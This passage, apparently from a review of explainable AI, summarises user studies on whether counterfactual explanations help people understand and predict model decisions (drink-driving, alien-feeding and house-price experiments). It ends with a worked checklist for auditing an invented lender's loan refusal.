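Their own experiment tested 127 participants with a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving, using five features: the amount drunk, the time spent drinking, weight, gender and whether the stomach is full. Participants first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also saw a counterfactual, such as how many fewer drinks would have put the person under the limit. A second group saw a causal explanation, which gave the number of drinks as the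 reason, and a control group saw only a restatement of the decision. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. The difference between the counterfactual and control groups is statistically reliable, but it amounts to only about four more correct answers out of 80. The causal group did not differ reliably from either of the others. People therefore learned something about the app from counterfactuals, but not demonstrably more than from a plain statement of the cause.

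The type of feature also mattered. Participants improved between the two phases on questions about gender and stomach fullness, but not on those about drinks, weight or time, whichever explanation they had seen. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values is responsible, since time spent drinking took 60 values in their materials and gender took two. If they are right, this is a problem for loan decisions, where income and debt can take thousands of values.

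Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether plausible counterfactuals teach people more than the closest ones. Participants played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on the mixture. The hidden rule was that plant 2 helped only in certain combinations with plants 4 and 5. After every second round, players saw a mixture that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, while the other saw one that had to come from the training data. An earlier experiment with the same game, in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), found that the closest counterfactuals helped players more than no explanation.

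Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to work better. They recruited 100 people and analysed 74 after excluding careless or inattentive players, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group had larger packs by the end, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12, the last. Averaged over all 12 rounds, the groups did not differ reliably.

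Playing well did not necessarily mean knowing the rule. When Kuhl and colleagues asked players which plants mattered, the group shown plausible counterfactuals did better than chance and the group shown the closest ones did not, although the two groups did not differ reliably from each other. A small change to a player's last choice may be easier to copy than to generalise from. The setting also limits how far the result applies to lending. Players did not know what aliens normally eat, so they could not benefit from realistic examples. A loan applicant knows a good deal about incomes and debts, and would probably notice an absurd suggestion.

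The largest of these experiments found no reliable benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with help from a random forest. Participants saw no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with a range for each feature. The counterfactuals described a house whose predicted price was €50,000 lower.

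In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's valuation and its explanation, then estimated the true price. Compared with no explanation, ranges reduced the error by about 0.16 standard deviations. Exact counterfactuals reduced it by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The study found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so it shows that ranges helped a little but not that they helped more than exact values, although Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior.

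In the next 20 trials, participants had to predict the model's valuation without seeing it first, and no group did better than the control group. This is the closest equivalent to the task in which Warren and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 percentage points. Their app used five features and gave a yes-or-no answer, while the house model used ten features and produced a price, so participants had more to learn from half as many examples in each phase. In early results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), counterfactuals helped people to act but did not significantly improve their understanding, and may have made them worse at predicting outcomes. One suggested reason is that a counterfactual draws attention to the few features a person could change and away from the rest of the model.

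### Satisfaction is a separate result

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what they have learned from it. In the driving experiment, the counterfactual group reported more satisfaction than the causal group (27.8 points against 22.8) and more trust (26.2 against 20.2), though its predictions were not reliably better. The control group, which saw only a restatement of the decision, scored 25.9 and 23.1, not reliably different from the counterfactual group. In the alien game, the two groups rated their explanations almost equally, even though one group ended with much larger packs.

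An explanation can also make people trust a system more without helping them understand it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated blood-sugar app, in which people who saw contrastive rules felt they understood the system better. However, they predicted its advice no better than a control group and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. In the house-price study, participants who saw ranges handed more decisions to the model, but only when they could see all the features. This helped them because the model was usually more accurate than they were. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether participants would have relied on a bad model just as readily.

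Preferences don't follow the standard measures closely either. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the counterfactual that proximity would select in 63.81% of cases. A model of how people choose, based on a second study in which 41 people faced credit applications over two days, predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), people who rated explanations of credit and staff-turnover decisions found directive explanations, which spell out the steps to take, more actionable than counterfactuals. Neither paper's ratings show whether anyone would have got a loan.

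Combining the automatic measures doesn't solve the problem. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of their seven measures, and the resulting predictions of people's ratings were usually worse than guessing the average. Even the direction of the correlations is uncertain. For mushrooms, the size of the change correlated negatively with the ratings, and they concluded that people preferred small changes. But their printed scale runs from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so unless they reversed the scores before the analysis, the correlations mean that people preferred larger changes.

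### Checking one loan refusal

The invented lender computes income − 0.5 × debt, in thousands of pounds, and approves at 40. The applicant earns 30 and owes 10. Suppose a search proposes an income of 44.4 and a debt of 8.8, which scores exactly 40. Someone at the lender should first confirm that the recorded income and debt are right, and then work through these questions:

1. Did the search return anything? Here it did. If it hadn't, the applicant should learn whether a solver had proved that no permitted change works or the program had simply given up.
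2. Is the answer valid after rounding? The application form takes whole thousands, so the proposal becomes 44 and 9. That scores 39.5, and the lender would refuse again. An income of 45 with a debt of 9 scores 40.5 and passes.
3. Is there a closer answer? The corrected proposal has an absolute distance of 16. Leaving the debt at 10 still gives a score of 40, at a distance of 15, and for this formula nothing closer works.
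4. How many features change? Only income does now. The lender should still mention debt, because repaying some of it would reduce the income required.
5. Does the answer resemble a real approved customer? One of them earned 47 and owed 10, so it does.
6. Does the answer hold up? Repeated searches, and searches from an income of 29 or 31, should all lead to about 45. The lender should also query incomes of 46, 50 and 60. This formula approves all three, but a neural network might not.
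7. Can the applicant do it? Few people can raise their pay by half. If this applicant could reach 42 at most, a new search with that limit would tell them to cut the debt to 4. They also need to know how long the offer stands, because the lender may retrain its model before they get there.
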